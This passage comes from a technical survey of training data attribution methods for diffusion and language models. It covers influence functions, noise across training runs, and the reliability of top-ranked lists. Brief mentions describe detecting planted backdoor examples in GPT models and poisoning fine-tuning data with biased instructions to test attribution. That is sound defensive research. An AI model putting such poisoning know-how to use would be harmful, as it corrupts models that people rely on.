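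Zheng and colleagues say they have no satisfactory theoretical explanation, but the chain rule suggests part of one. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the prediction with respect to the parameters, the gradient of the loss is 2Jᵀ(ε_θ − ε) and the gradient of the squared prediction is 2Jᵀε_θ. In a well-trained network, ε_θ − ε is mostly the part of the noise that the network couldn't predict, which varies randomly between draws. This would make the loss gradient noisier, which fits the table: the loss was still improving between 100 and 1,000 timesteps, while the squared prediction had nearly levelled off. The largest entry, which depends on a single number in the output, also needed many timesteps. But the gap is still wide at 1,000 timesteps, so too few timesteps can't be the whole explanation.

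The Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS, 2025) estimates how much the model's noise predictions, rather than its loss, would change if a training image were missing. This matters because a model can change what it generates while its loss stays nearly the same. DAS still computes the estimate from randomly projected gradients of the denoising loss.

*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* keeps the loss but improves the curvature approximation. It replaces the random projection with K-FAC, which approximates each layer's curvature matrix using two smaller factors. It can estimate influence on several substitutes for the image's probability, including the denoising loss, the weighted bound in the table above, and the probability of the sequence of denoising steps that produced the image. Without method-specific tuning, it outperformed earlier methods on the LDS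 and in tests that removed the most influential images and retrained the model. This counts against the idea that the loss is simply the wrong thing to differentiate, because a better curvature matrix can make up for at least part of its disadvantage.

### TID

Liu and colleagues combine an aim like that of DAS with K-FAC curvature. Their method's full name is Training-data Influence via score Discrepancy. It defines the influence of a training image as the average squared difference between two models' outputs on noisy versions of the query, where one of the models trained without the image. To estimate this without retraining, they proceed in four steps:

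1. Approximate the change in output by a straight line, as the derivative of the output times the change in the parameters.
2. Replace the thousands of output numbers with their sum, so that the derivative becomes a single gradient u for the query and v for the training image.
3. Estimate the change in parameters from removing the image as proportional to G⁻¹v, where G is the curvature matrix for the summed output.
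4. Multiply, square, and average over shared draws:

TID(z, q) = E[(uᵀG⁻¹v)²]

In practice, they approximate G with K-FAC and scale each layer's gradient factors to length 1.

Squaring removes the sign, so a high TID score shows that an image matters to the query but not whether it supports or opposes it. Summing the outputs also departs from the definition, because a change that raises half the numbers and lowers the other half by the same amount would count as no change. The theory therefore motivates the general form of the score, but the argument for its details depends on experiments.

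Liu and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, ArtBench-10 (paintings in ten styles) and MS-COCO (captioned photographs). They generated query images, removed every training image that ranked in the top 2% for any query, retrained from scratch, and regenerated the queries from the same starting noise. Models retrained without a random set of images produce nearly the same pictures, so a visible change suggests that the removed images mattered. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a picture changes more after the targeted removal than after a random removal of equal size. The figures below are averages over four measures of image similarity and six runs.

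| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image similarity (CLIP features) | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| Image similarity (DINO features) | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

MUCS fine-tunes the model to forget the query and then checks which training images' losses changed. It needs a new fine-tuning run for every query. TID's lead over MUCS is clearest on ArtBench-10, where the standard errors are about 0.01. On the other two datasets, the standard errors are 0.02 to 0.03, and the differences between TID and MUCS are not much larger. On MS-COCO, plain similarity between DINO features, which uses no gradients or other information about the model, did as well as DAS. The comparison leaves out the K-FAC framework, the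 gradient method most similar to TID. The AUC also counts a change in the picture in any direction as a success, which suits a score without a sign.

Liu and colleagues then changed one part of TID at a time on CIFAR-10:

| Variant | AUC |
|---|---|
| TID | 0.835 |
| Squared size of the output instead of the sum | 0.814 |
| Denoising loss instead of the sum | 0.757 |
| Independent draws | 0.758 |
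| Gradient lengths restored | 0.783 |
| Curvature from resampled targets | 0.792 |
| Both correction factors from the theory added | 0.838 |

The loss again did worst of the measures tried, as it did in D-TRAK, which used a different test and a different kind of curvature. The derivation calls for two correction factors, the training error on the image and its leverage (how far the image pulls the fit towards itself), but they made almost no difference.

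For language models, Grosse and colleagues preferred curvature computed with targets resampled from the model's own predictions, but TID did better without resampling. This finding may not carry over to an ordinary influence function on the loss, because TID differentiates the summed output and normalises its gradients.

### A student that needs no gradients

TID repeats its pass over the training set for every query. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues trained a small network, TIDE, to reproduce TID's rankings from the diffusion model's internal activations. TIDE turns the activations from one forward pass into an embedding of 768 numbers. The score is the cosine between two embeddings.

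For each training batch, the program adds noise to all the images using one shared draw and runs a single forward and backward pass per image. This gives TID scores for every pair of images in the batch, along with the activations TIDE needs. TIDE then learns to rank the pairs in TID's order, and training penalizes mistakes near the top of a ranking more than mistakes further down. Because TID can score any batch during training, TIDE doesn't need a fixed set of scored pairs prepared and stored beforehand, as an earlier method distilled from unlearning did.

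After that, the training images' embeddings can stay on disk. A new query requires one forward pass per draw and a search for the nearest embeddings. This takes milliseconds, which is less time than generating the image and four to five orders of magnitude less than TID takes per query.

TIDE was somewhat less accurate than TID on ArtBench-10 and MS-COCO. On CIFAR-10 it scored slightly higher, but by less than one standard error. Each TIDE network works only for the diffusion model and dataset it was trained on, so it makes sense for a model that will receive many queries. For a few dozen queries, running TID directly avoids the extra training and approximation.

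### Motion and clip length in video

A video's gradient reflects both how things look and how they move. Wu and colleagues built Motive to study movement alone. It tracks how far each point moves between frames and weights the denoising loss by that distance, so static backgrounds contribute little to the gradient. Motive then compresses each clip's weighted gradient to 512 numbers and scores a pair of clips by the cosine between their compressed gradients, without using a curvature matrix.

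To save computation, Motive uses one fixed timestep (751 of 1,000) and one noise pattern for all clips. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.66 with one based on ten evenly spaced timesteps. Wu and colleagues conclude that a single timestep is sufficient, but ten timesteps are a weak reference. When Bettencourt and colleagues later tested the same video model, 16 stratified timesteps reached a correlation of only 0.407 with the full 768. The two experiments used different queries and very different numbers of candidates, so their figures can't be combined directly. Still, a correlation of 0.66 with a ranking that may itself be unstable gives little support to the exact order of the clips.

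Compression adds more error. With 512 numbers, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.747 with uncompressed ones, and using 2,048 numbers raised this only to 0.761. If the errors from compression and from using one timestep are unrelated, the final ranking would have a correlation of about 0.5 with an uncompressed ten-timestep ranking.

These noisy scores were still good enough to select a large group of clips. Wu and colleagues scored about 10,000 clips for 50 queries covering ten kinds of motion, such as rolling and floating, and gave each clip a vote for every query where it was among the highest-scoring. They then fine-tuned the model on the 10% of clips with the most votes. It scored 47.6% on a benchmark measure of how much movement the generated videos contain, compared with 41.3% when fine-tuned on a random 10% and 42.0% on the full set. When the clips were selected without the motion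 weighting, the model scored 43.8%. Voting over many queries averages out some of the noise, and the order of clips within the selected 10% doesn't matter, so this result is only weak evidence that the top five clips for a single query are reliable.

Clip length distorted the scores more than anything else Wu and colleagues report. When clips kept their original lengths, scores correlated with length at 0.78, and the top clips for a floating query had nothing obvious in common. The paper describes dividing each gradient by the number of frames, but this can't change the final score because Motive then scales every gradient to a norm of 1. Wu and colleagues also converted every clip to 81 frames at 16 frames per second, which cut the correlation with length by 54%.

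Length can affect even a cosine, because a longer clip averages its gradient over more frames and more noise, which makes the gradient less noisy and shrinks the cosine less. Converting the clips to a common length before computing gradients addresses this, while rescaling afterwards does not. If a 54% cut means that about half the original correlation is left, length still has some effect on the ranking, so it is worth correlating the scores with the clips' original lengths before interpreting the top of the list.

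## Measuring how much scores change between training runs

Suppose someone trains a model twice, once with a document and once without it, and the query's loss is 0.02 higher without it. The document may account for part of that difference, but so may the random initialisation and data order, which also changed. Another pair of runs would give a different number. The leave-one-out effect is therefore random even when measured by retraining, and gradient-based scores also vary between runs.

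### When training noise exceeds the effect

In a single pair of runs,

measured effect = Δ + ε − ε′

Here Δ is the leave-one-out influence averaged over training runs, and ε and ε′ are the training noise in the two runs. If the runs are independent and each has noise variance σ², the measured effect has a standard deviation of √2 σ, so the noise exceeds the effect when √2 σ > |Δ|. If we average R runs with the example and R runs without it, |Δ| exceeds two standard deviations of the difference in averages only if R > 8σ²/Δ².

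R can be very large for a single example. Vary and colleagues retrained models on random subsets of their data and divided the variance due to training noise by the variance due to the choice of subset. The median ratio over queries was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 0.19 for BERT on a language-understanding task. Changing the subset changes many examples at once, so one example has a far smaller effect. If each subset holds half of 5,000 examples and their effects add up, the variance between subsets is about 1,250 times the squared effect of a typical example. At GPT-2's ratio of 0.39, detecting that effect would take about 3,900 runs with the example and 3,900 without it.

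Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Even a perfect method's scores would be expected to correlate poorly with a handful of leave-one-out retrainings. In reinforcement learning, the environment adds further randomness, and *RL-IF* (2026) reports that there, too, removing one training record often has a negligible effect while retraining runs vary substantially.

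### Early evidence from small image classifiers

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured this noise in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. They used 150 handwritten digits from three classes of MNIST and 500 photographs from CIFAR-10, sets small enough that they could remove each training image in turn. For each removal, they trained a two-layer convolutional network ten times and kept the checkpoints from the last five epochs. This gave them 50 models trained without the image to compare with 50 trained on the full set. They counted an effect as dominated by noise when its standard deviation exceeded its average absolute size. For normally distributed effects, this happens when the mean is less than about 0.73 standard deviations from zero.

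They also computed a p-value for each pair of training and test images. This is the probability of an average effect at least as large as the one observed if the true mean were zero. The table shows averages over all pairs.

| Training set | What varied | Leave-one-out | Influence function | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | initialisation | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
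| MNIST | batch order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | initialisation | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10 | batch order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

The paper also gives 0.623 for leave-one-out on CIFAR-10 with varied batch order, without explaining the difference. On MNIST, almost every image had a consistent effect when the initialisation stayed the same, but many effects became unreliable when it changed. Larger training sets and models didn't make the effects more reliable. With all 60,000 MNIST images and varied initialisation, the mean p-value for leave-one-out was 0.761. With 150 images and varied batch order, the mean p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.786 when a vision transformer replaced the small network.

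The cosine column shows why a method should not be judged by its stability. On MNIST with varied initialisation, cosine scores barely changed between runs although the true effects did, which Nguyen and colleagues call overconfident. In the MNIST setting they examined most closely, no method's average scores correlated with the average leave-one-out effects. The scores were a better guide to which effects were noisy, because for every method except the cosine, a score's standard deviation across runs correlated well with that of the true effect. Some pairs were stable in every experiment with a convolutional network, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs.

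### A test that counts each model fifty times

The test understates the noise, which makes these p-values too low. To find the spread of the effect, Nguyen and colleagues paired each of the 50 models trained on everything with each of the 50 trained without the image. The test treats the resulting 2,500 differences as independent, although they come from only 100 models. With 100 independent models, the average difference would have a standard error of σ√(2/50) = 0.2σ. The test's formula gives 0.028σ, about seven times too small. The five checkpoints from each run also resemble each other, so the true number of independent models may be closer to ten per side, which would make the standard error about sixteen times too small.

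Another feature of the experiment pushes the p-values up. When initialisation varied, the runs with and without an image started from the same ten initialisations, so their losses probably rose and fell together. The average difference therefore varies less than it would for unrelated models, but the test's measure of spread does not account for the matching. A valid test gives p-values that average 0.5 on pure noise, so a mean of 0.692 suggests that this second problem had the larger effect on CIFAR-10.

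Comparing each run with its partner from the same initialisation and counting ten runs instead of 2,500 pairings would fix both problems. The current experiment is better evidence that effects change between runs than of how much they change.

### Influence as a hypothesis test

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) show in *F-INE* that a small change in training order can change an example's score. They trained a small network on MNIST twice, swapping only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. Existing methods gave the same image a high score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later.

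Their alternative defines influence by how easily someone could tell from the trained model whether an example had been in the data. A test for this can make two errors: deciding that the example was missing when it was present (at rate α), or that it was present when it was missing (at rate β). The influence is

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. If the outputs with and without the example follow bell curves of equal width, the size of μ is |Δ|/σ, the effect divided by the training noise. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a test would notice the absence of an example with μ = 1 about 26% of the time, and with μ = 3 about 91% of the time.

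An average can't always order examples by importance, as Panda and colleagues show with two harmful examples. Removing A always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing B raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten, so the average gain is the same. Removing A is better for someone who will retrain once, and removing B is better for someone who will train many models and keep the best. Panda and colleagues argue that this ambiguity fades in practice because training consists of many similar small steps. By a result like the central limit theorem, the combined trade-off between α and β then approaches the bell-curve form, which the single number μ describes completely.

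Measuring μ by retraining would take hundreds of runs. The f-INE algorithm instead collects gradient similarities during training. At each checkpoint, it compares the query's gradient with the gradients of a random batch that includes the example and of another batch that doesn't. It computes the same similarities for a second model trained alongside the first, and subtracts them to remove trends that both models share. After about a hundred checkpoints, it has two sets of numbers, tries every threshold for separating them, and keeps the largest μ. Panda and colleagues describe this as a single training run, although it trains two models. Both models train on the example throughout, so f-INE measures variation within training, which may differ from the variation between runs that the definition is based on.

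To test f-INE, the researchers added 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden, and another 50 about abortion, to a set of instruction-tuning data, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with three different seeds. They compared f-INE with LESS, which averages the cosine similarity between gradients over checkpoints. For Biden, the top 20% of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60% of the biased instructions, compared with 44% for LESS. One subtly biased story had unusually high similarity at a few checkpoints, which f-INE detected but averaging hid.

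Over the whole dataset, f-INE's scores also had a 64% lower coefficient of variation across seeds. The coefficient is the standard deviation of an example's score divided by the absolute value of its mean, so it becomes very large when the mean is near zero. The subtly biased story scored 0.04 with LESS and 2.64 with f-INE. Keeping the largest μ over all thresholds tends to push f-INE's scores away from zero, which lowers the coefficient even if the ranking is no more stable. A rank correlation between seeds would have avoided this problem.

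### Predicting the distribution of retrained models

Distributional attribution, the approach of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, proceeds in three steps:

1. Train several models on the full data and record the output m of each on the query.
2. For each model, predict the change in its output if the example were missing, δ = (1/N) ∇m · r. Here N is the number of training examples, ∇m is the gradient of the output and r is the derivative of the final parameters as the example's weight falls.
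3. Add each δ to its m, and compare the original outputs with the shifted ones.

The comparison can use the average, the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of outputs would have to move to match the other. Because each model is compared with a shifted copy of itself, ε and ε′ drop out. The only remaining noise is the variation in δ between runs, which can be far smaller than the difference between two separately trained models, so scores can be usable even when leave-one-out retraining is too noisy to use.

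The same numbers show whether an example makes training less repeatable. For small shifts, the variance of the output changes by about 2 Cov(m, δ), so removing an example increases the spread if the removal raises outputs already high and lowers those already low. On MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used this approach to find training images whose removal would change the variance of an output but hardly affect its average, and they confirmed the predictions by retraining.

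The theory of Mlodozeniec and colleagues also gives influence functions a new justification. The usual derivation assumes that the loss has one minimum and that training finds it. They instead follow r through training. Up to constant factors, each step changes r by −ηHr, plus ηv when the batch contains the example, where H is the curvature matrix, v is the example's gradient and η is the step size. On average, these changes balance when Hr = v, which gives r = H⁻¹v, the influence function. Different runs can end in different minima, each with its own influence function, so averaging the scores over runs estimates the average effect of removing the example.

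The proof needs several other assumptions:

- The step size shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough for training to keep making progress.
- Training converges quickly enough to a local minimum. If it approaches a saddle point instead, r should grow without limit.
- The example's gradient has no component in directions where the loss is completely flat.
- Curvature in the remaining directions stays away from zero.

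On a small regression task predicting concrete strength, the correlation between the followed derivative and the influence function reached about 0.9 late in training. Language-model pretraining usually stops well before a minimum, so the theorem is less informative about scores for those models.

### Sampling around one model

Other methods create variation deliberately, by disturbing a finished model and watching which losses change together. Bayesian influence functions, from Kreer and colleagues, draw parameters w from a distribution proportional to

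exp(−Σᵢ ℓᵢ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i, w\* is the trained model and γ sets how tightly the samples stay near it. Each sampling step is a small gradient step plus random noise. The covariance between a training example's loss and the query's loss over these samples equals the rate at which extra weight on the example would lower the query's average loss. To first order, this is the damped influence function.

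In retraining tests on CIFAR-10, Bayesian influence functions matched EK-FAC within the margin of error and did slightly better on smaller datasets, though EK-FAC was about five times faster. They did worse than EK-FAC in tests that fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a very small language model, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling. On the largest Pythia models, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, Bayesian influence functions were about a hundred times faster, because EK-FAC has to fit its curvature approximation first.

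*DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sampling with K short fine-tuning runs from the same model. Each run uses a random subset of the data and adds a random push along every example's gradient. The curvature of the loss determines how far each push moves the parameters, so the covariance of two examples' losses across the K models is approximately proportional to their influence-function score. This avoids computing the curvature matrix. In practice, the method uses the correlation instead of the covariance, which prevents examples with very large gradients from dominating.

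The correlation is itself noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 for two unrelated examples and 50 models. Pan and colleagues fitted a curve to the LDS on CIFAR-10. It gives about 0.09 for 10 models, 0.13 for 20 and 0.16 for 50, and barely rises after that. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics examples, removed up to 3,000 of the highest-ranked ones and retrained. Accuracy fell further with DAUNCE's rankings than with those of LoGra, which scores compressed gradients. In an instruction-following test with Llama-3.1-8B, DAUNCE was slightly behind LoGra when they removed 5,000 of 20,000 examples and ahead when they removed more. A simplified version of DAUNCE works through a fine-tuning service without access to gradients, and retrieved planted backdoor examples for OpenAI's GPT models.

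Kreer and colleagues describe their method as a form of distributional attribution, but all of its samples lie near one trained model, as do DAUNCE's. Training from a new initialisation could produce a quite different model, so agreement between these samples is weak evidence that another training run would give the same ranking.

### This model or the average model

Researchers disagree about which influence is worth estimating. Ilyas and Engstrom, whose method MAGIC fixes the randomness of training, want the influence on one particular model, because an average over models that nobody trained doesn't explain the one in use. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) defines influence more narrowly, as the effect of removing an example from one particular training step while keeping the order of all the other data unchanged. It finds that examples seen early or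 late in training affect the final model more than those in the middle, so two identical documents can have different influences.

For someone who wants to know what a document teaches models in general, differences in its scores between training runs are noise. Nguyen and colleagues credit *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) with recommending expected scores for this reason, and argue for examining the variance too. When Lee and colleagues repeated MAGIC with different seeds and training settings, the rankings were almost unrelated.

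Both sides can be right because, in Li and colleagues' terms, each specifies a different counterfactual training process. Averaging accurate single-model scores over seeds gives the scores for the average model, but the scores for any one run can't be recovered from that average.

The better target depends on the decision. An engineer investigating why a deployed model produced a harmful answer, or whether a poisoned document affected a particular release, needs the influence on that model. The average across runs is better for choosing data for the next model, because the next run will have a new data order and perhaps a new initialisation. General claims about which documents help a model learn a skill also require the average. The variance across runs matters more than either when the concern is that an occasional run will turn out badly.

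Choosing which scores to use is harder when they determine payments to data owners. A dispute over one generated image concerns the model that made it, so that model's scores are the relevant ones. For regular payments, averaging scores across training runs seems fairer, because otherwise two owners of identical texts could be paid different amounts depending on how the data was shuffled.

### Estimating the noise from two runs

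A minimum of two independent runs is enough for a first estimate of attribution noise:

1. Train two models on the same data with the same recipe, changing the initialisation and the data order. If the method uses random projections or sampled losses, draw new ones for each model.
2. Score the same training examples for exactly the same query. If the query is a generated text, keep that text and don't generate a new one with the second model.
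3. Rescale each set of scores to the same mean and variance, since a shift or a positive factor doesn't change a ranking.
4. Subtract one set from the other. The noise variance of a single set is half the variance of the differences.
5. Subtract the noise variance from the total variance to get the signal variance, and average the two sets.

For example, suppose four documents score 4, 2, 1 and −1 in one run, and 2, 4, 0 and 0 in the other, on scales that are already similar. The differences are 2, −2, 1 and −1. Their variance is 3.33, and the noise variance of a single run is half that, 1.67. The two sets of scores have an average variance of 4, which leaves 2.33 for the signal and gives a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.71. Averaging the two runs gives scores of 3, 3, 0.5 and −0.5 and halves the noise variance to 0.83. A reliable estimate needs far more than four documents, but the calculation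 is the same.

The correlation r between the scores from two runs gives the same information. The noise-to-signal ratio is c = (1 − r)/r. The average of E sets of scores has an expected correlation of 1/√(1 + c/E) with the average over infinitely many runs.

| Correlation between two runs | c | One run against the ideal average | Five runs | Runs needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1 |
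| 0.50 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 5 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 18 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 81 |

These figures concern noise only, so a high value doesn't show that the scores predict retraining.

Published rankings fall at both ends of this range. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) scored the synthetic pretraining tasks of a model for tabular data and compared the rankings across seeds and checkpoints. Stability was 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn and 0.78 for TRAK. Adding up the scores of all tasks generated by the same mechanism raised these figures to 0.91, 0.84 and 0.84. Lee and colleagues' MAGIC rankings would need at least dozens of runs, probably because MAGIC follows the exact path of one run.

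Vary and colleagues apply the same reasoning to scores summed over random subsets of the data. Two sets of scores were usually enough to predict how much a larger ensemble would improve the LDS. Single-model TRAK was noisier and needed five sets on CIFAR-10.

The procedure gives one noise level for the whole ranking, but Nguyen and colleagues found that noise can differ between examples. Two runs give only one difference per example, which is too little to estimate the noise of each example separately. With five or more runs, a standard deviation is worth computing for each example near the top of the ranking.

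The measured variation also depends on how the runs differ. Park and colleagues train each of TRAK's models on a different random subset to estimate the average leave-one-out effect over many possible datasets. Differences between those models include the effect of the missing data, so they overstate the noise from training alone. TRAK's formula also allows several ways of averaging. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) averages the part of the score that comes from the gradients and drops the factor that depends on the model's error. When a model is very confident, that factor can round to zero, which makes the example's score zero too. Dropping it didn't make predictions worse, and often improved them.

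### When only one run exists

Nobody is likely to pretrain a large language model a second time just to measure attribution noise. If the question is about that particular model, it is enough to repeat the random projections, the sampled losses and the curvature estimate with new seeds and average the resulting scores.

To support a claim about models in general, researchers need some substitute for independent runs. If they are studying fine-tuning data, the simplest choice is to repeat the fine-tuning from the same base model with new data orders, which takes far less compute than pretraining. These runs are independent except that they share a base model.

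*Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (2024) creates variants of a single model by randomly switching off parts of the network or by training small sets of added parameters (LoRA). Averaging scores over these variants improved attribution with much less compute than training separate models. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) instead measures how sensitive a finished model is to an example when training continues. Ideally, one averages this sensitivity over random seeds. The paper's experiments use 100 different data orders, and a tenth of the original learning rate when the optimiser stays the same.

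Another option is to use checkpoints saved during a single run. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) averages dot-product scores over the epochs of one fine-tuning run and subtracts the base model's score. This method traced false statements in a model's summaries to the training examples behind them with an average area under the curve of 91.64%, where 50% is chance. Averaging smooths out differences in how closely the model fits the data at each epoch. But checkpoints from one run share an initialisation and most of their training history, so their agreement is likely to overstate how well separate runs would agree.

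All of these substitutes stay close to one trained model, so the noise they reveal is best treated as a lower limit. To estimate the rest, one can train several much smaller models from scratch on the same data, or on a sample of it, and measure the correlation between their rankings. *Small-to-Large Generalization* supports this use of small models by reporting that data influences models consistently across scale. The amount of noise may still differ with scale, and the larger models in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments were less stable. If the small models' rankings disagree, the ranking from the single large run should be taken to describe that model only.

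## Judging what noise does to the ranking

The noise-to-signal ratio describes the whole ranking, but most people read only the top. Noise does the most damage there, because sorting by score selects examples with large positive errors as well as those with large influence.

### Why errors collect at the top

Suppose a training set has one million examples, of which one has a true influence of 4 on the query and the rest have none. Each score is the true influence plus a random error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability of an error above 4 is about 0.000032, so about 32 of the million examples will have one. The only influential example therefore typically ranks about 33rd, behind 32 examples with no influence. The highest of their scores is usually about 4.9.

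Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes it as an upward bias in the observed value of the best-looking candidate. The bias is worst when many candidates are close together. If we score the million examples again with fresh noise, those 32 will average zero and a different 32 will take their places. More generally, if scores from two runs follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, examples that scored 4 standard deviations above the mean in one run will average only 2 in the other.

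The influential example's score also has an error, so 33rd is only its typical rank. If the error is −1, about 1,350 other examples outscore it, and if the error is +1, it probably comes first. A 95% interval for its rank runs from first to about 20,700th. Averaging four independent sets of scores halves the standard deviation of the noise. An example with no influence then needs an error of eight standard deviations to score above 4, which practically never happens.

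Suppose instead that ten of the million examples have an influence of 4. An example that scores exactly 4 in a single run has only about a 3% chance of being one of the ten, because examples without influence are so much more common. If we average four runs, an example that scores 4 is almost certainly one of the ten.

The number of candidates matters as much as the noise. With 300 candidates, the example with influence 4 would nearly always come first, but with 19.6 million, about 620 others would typically outscore it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found a drop of this size when they used TRAK, which scores compressed gradients, to look for sentences stating a given fact. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when a correct sentence always comes first, fell from 0.401 with 300 wrong candidates per query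 to 0.001 when they searched all 19.6 million sentences. They attribute the poor result mainly to the quantity TRAK differentiates and to its lack of correction for gradient length, so selection among noisy scores is not the whole explanation. Success on a few hundred candidates is still little evidence that a method can search a corpus.

### Uneven noise

Now suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 3 for 1% of the million examples and still has a standard deviation of 1 for the other 99%.

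| Noise | Score sets averaged | Examples without influence that score above 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for all | 1 | about 32 |
| 1 for all | 4 | practically none |
| 3 for 1% of examples, 1 for the rest | 1 | about 940 |
| 3 for 1% of examples, 1 for the rest | 4 | about 38 |

In a single run, about 910 of the 940 come from the noisy 1%, and after averaging, all 38 do. The expected number falls below one only once eight sets of scores are averaged. The noisiest examples therefore largely determine the top of the list, even when they are a small minority and the typical example is scored quite accurately.

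Noise varies between training examples partly because their gradients differ in length. If the query gradient contains an error e, its dot product with a training gradient v changes by e · v. When e has no preferred direction, the standard deviation of this change is proportional to the length of v, so an example with a gradient three times as long has three times the noise. The same e enters every score, so the scores of examples with similar gradients also rise or fall together, and a single error can put a group of related documents at the top of the ranking.

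Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, trained a logistic regression on handwritten digits, then retrained it without each of 100 training examples in turn. The error in the predicted parameters grew linearly with the length of the removed example's gradient. When they traced private information in language models, samples containing a few tokens with very large gradients kept appearing at the top, although retraining without them sometimes changed nothing. Part of this error comes from the assumptions behind influence functions, so it is bias rather than noise.

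Grosse and colleagues also found sequences near the top of their lists whose influence came from only a handful of tokens. These sequences often looked irrelevant to the query, so the researchers filtered them out. They divided the square root of the sum of squared token influences by the sum of their absolute values, and marked a sequence as spurious if this ratio exceeded 2/3. If m tokens contribute equally, the ratio is 1/√m, so the filter removes sequences that depend on roughly one or two tokens. For one arithmetic query to their smallest model, they skipped five top sequences that merely repeated tokens such as "add". They say it is still unclear whether such sequences reflect errors in the algorithm or real influence. Scoring them again with new random seeds would help, because a high score caused by random error should not recur.

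### When correlation and the top of the list disagree

Two runs' scores can correlate highly over the whole list even when the top of the ranking is unreliable. For example, if two runs each give normally distributed scores to a million examples, and the scores have a correlation of 0.9, which would be excellent for this field, the two top-20 lists share only about six examples. The top scores are extreme partly because of their errors, and a slightly lower score in the second run is enough to drop an example out of the top 20.

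The reverse happens when influence is concentrated. Suppose twenty of the million examples have an influence of 10, the rest have none, and the noise is 1 throughout. Any two runs will almost certainly put the same twenty at the top, but the correlation between the full rankings will be close to zero because noise alone determines the order of the other 999,980 examples.

Overlap figures also depend on how deep the list goes. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compared influence scores for 200 training examples across two sets of evaluation prompts. The rank correlation was 0.862. The top-50 Jaccard index, the number of shared examples divided by the number in either list, was 0.667, which means the two lists shared 40 examples. If the scores were normally distributed with the same rank correlation, the lists would share about 37, so the top was no less stable than the rest. But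 the top 50 is a quarter of this dataset, so the result is weak evidence about the stability of the top 50 of a million.

Grosse and colleagues scanned over five million training sequences with their 52-billion-parameter model and examined the 500 most influential for each query. For most queries, a power law fitted this tail best. They report exponents (α) of 2.1, 2.28 and 2.57 for three queries and say that the standard deviation is infinite when α is below 3. That is true if α describes the density of scores, but their printed formula uses it for the cumulative distribution. Under the density convention, the score at rank r is proportional to r^(−1/(α−1)). The first score is then typically 1.6 to 1.9 times the second, while the 100th is less than 1% above the 101st. If the noise is equal at every rank, the first few places could be stable while the order around the 100th is arbitrary.

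*Kernelized Parameter Sensitivity Atlases for Amortized Conditional Interpretability* (2026) ranks groups of parameters, but its condition for a correct list is general. The top k are exactly right if every error is smaller than half the gap between the scores at ranks k and k+1. Among a million normally distributed errors, the largest is about 5 standard deviations, so guaranteeing a correct list takes a gap of about 10 standard deviations. Few lists will meet this condition, but it is a good reason to end a list at a wide gap in the scores instead of at a round number.

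Uneven noise can produce extreme scores, so a heavy tail in the scores doesn't prove that the influences are heavy-tailed. Grosse and colleagues also measure concentration by the share of all positive influence that belongs to the top 1% of sequences. In their 22-billion-parameter model, this share was between 12% and 52%, depending on the query. If the scores were only Gaussian noise, it would be 6.7%. The upper end of their range is therefore strong evidence of concentration, but the lower end is not far above the noise level. They note that discarding negative scores overstates the contribution of any part of the distribution that behaves like a random walk.

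In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the total size of a query's influences also varied by many orders of magnitude between queries, and on CIFAR-10 the overall squared error depended almost entirely on the quarter of queries with the largest influences. The small influences were still informative, since exact scores predicted retrained models nearly as well for the quarter of queries with the smallest influences (an LDS of 0.88) as for the quarter with the largest (0.92). Judging each query's list separately is therefore better than pooling raw scores or errors across queries.

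### What TRAK preserves

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, studied mathematically how much of a ranking survives TRAK's approximations. They compare two extremes, a training example that is identical to the query and one that is statistically independent of it. Let β\* be the true parameter vector, n the number of training examples, d the number of parameters and k the number of dimensions after random projection. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the influences and scores have these sizes:

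| | Identical to the query | Independent of the query |
|---|---|---|
| True influence | ‖β\*‖²/n | ‖β\*‖/n |
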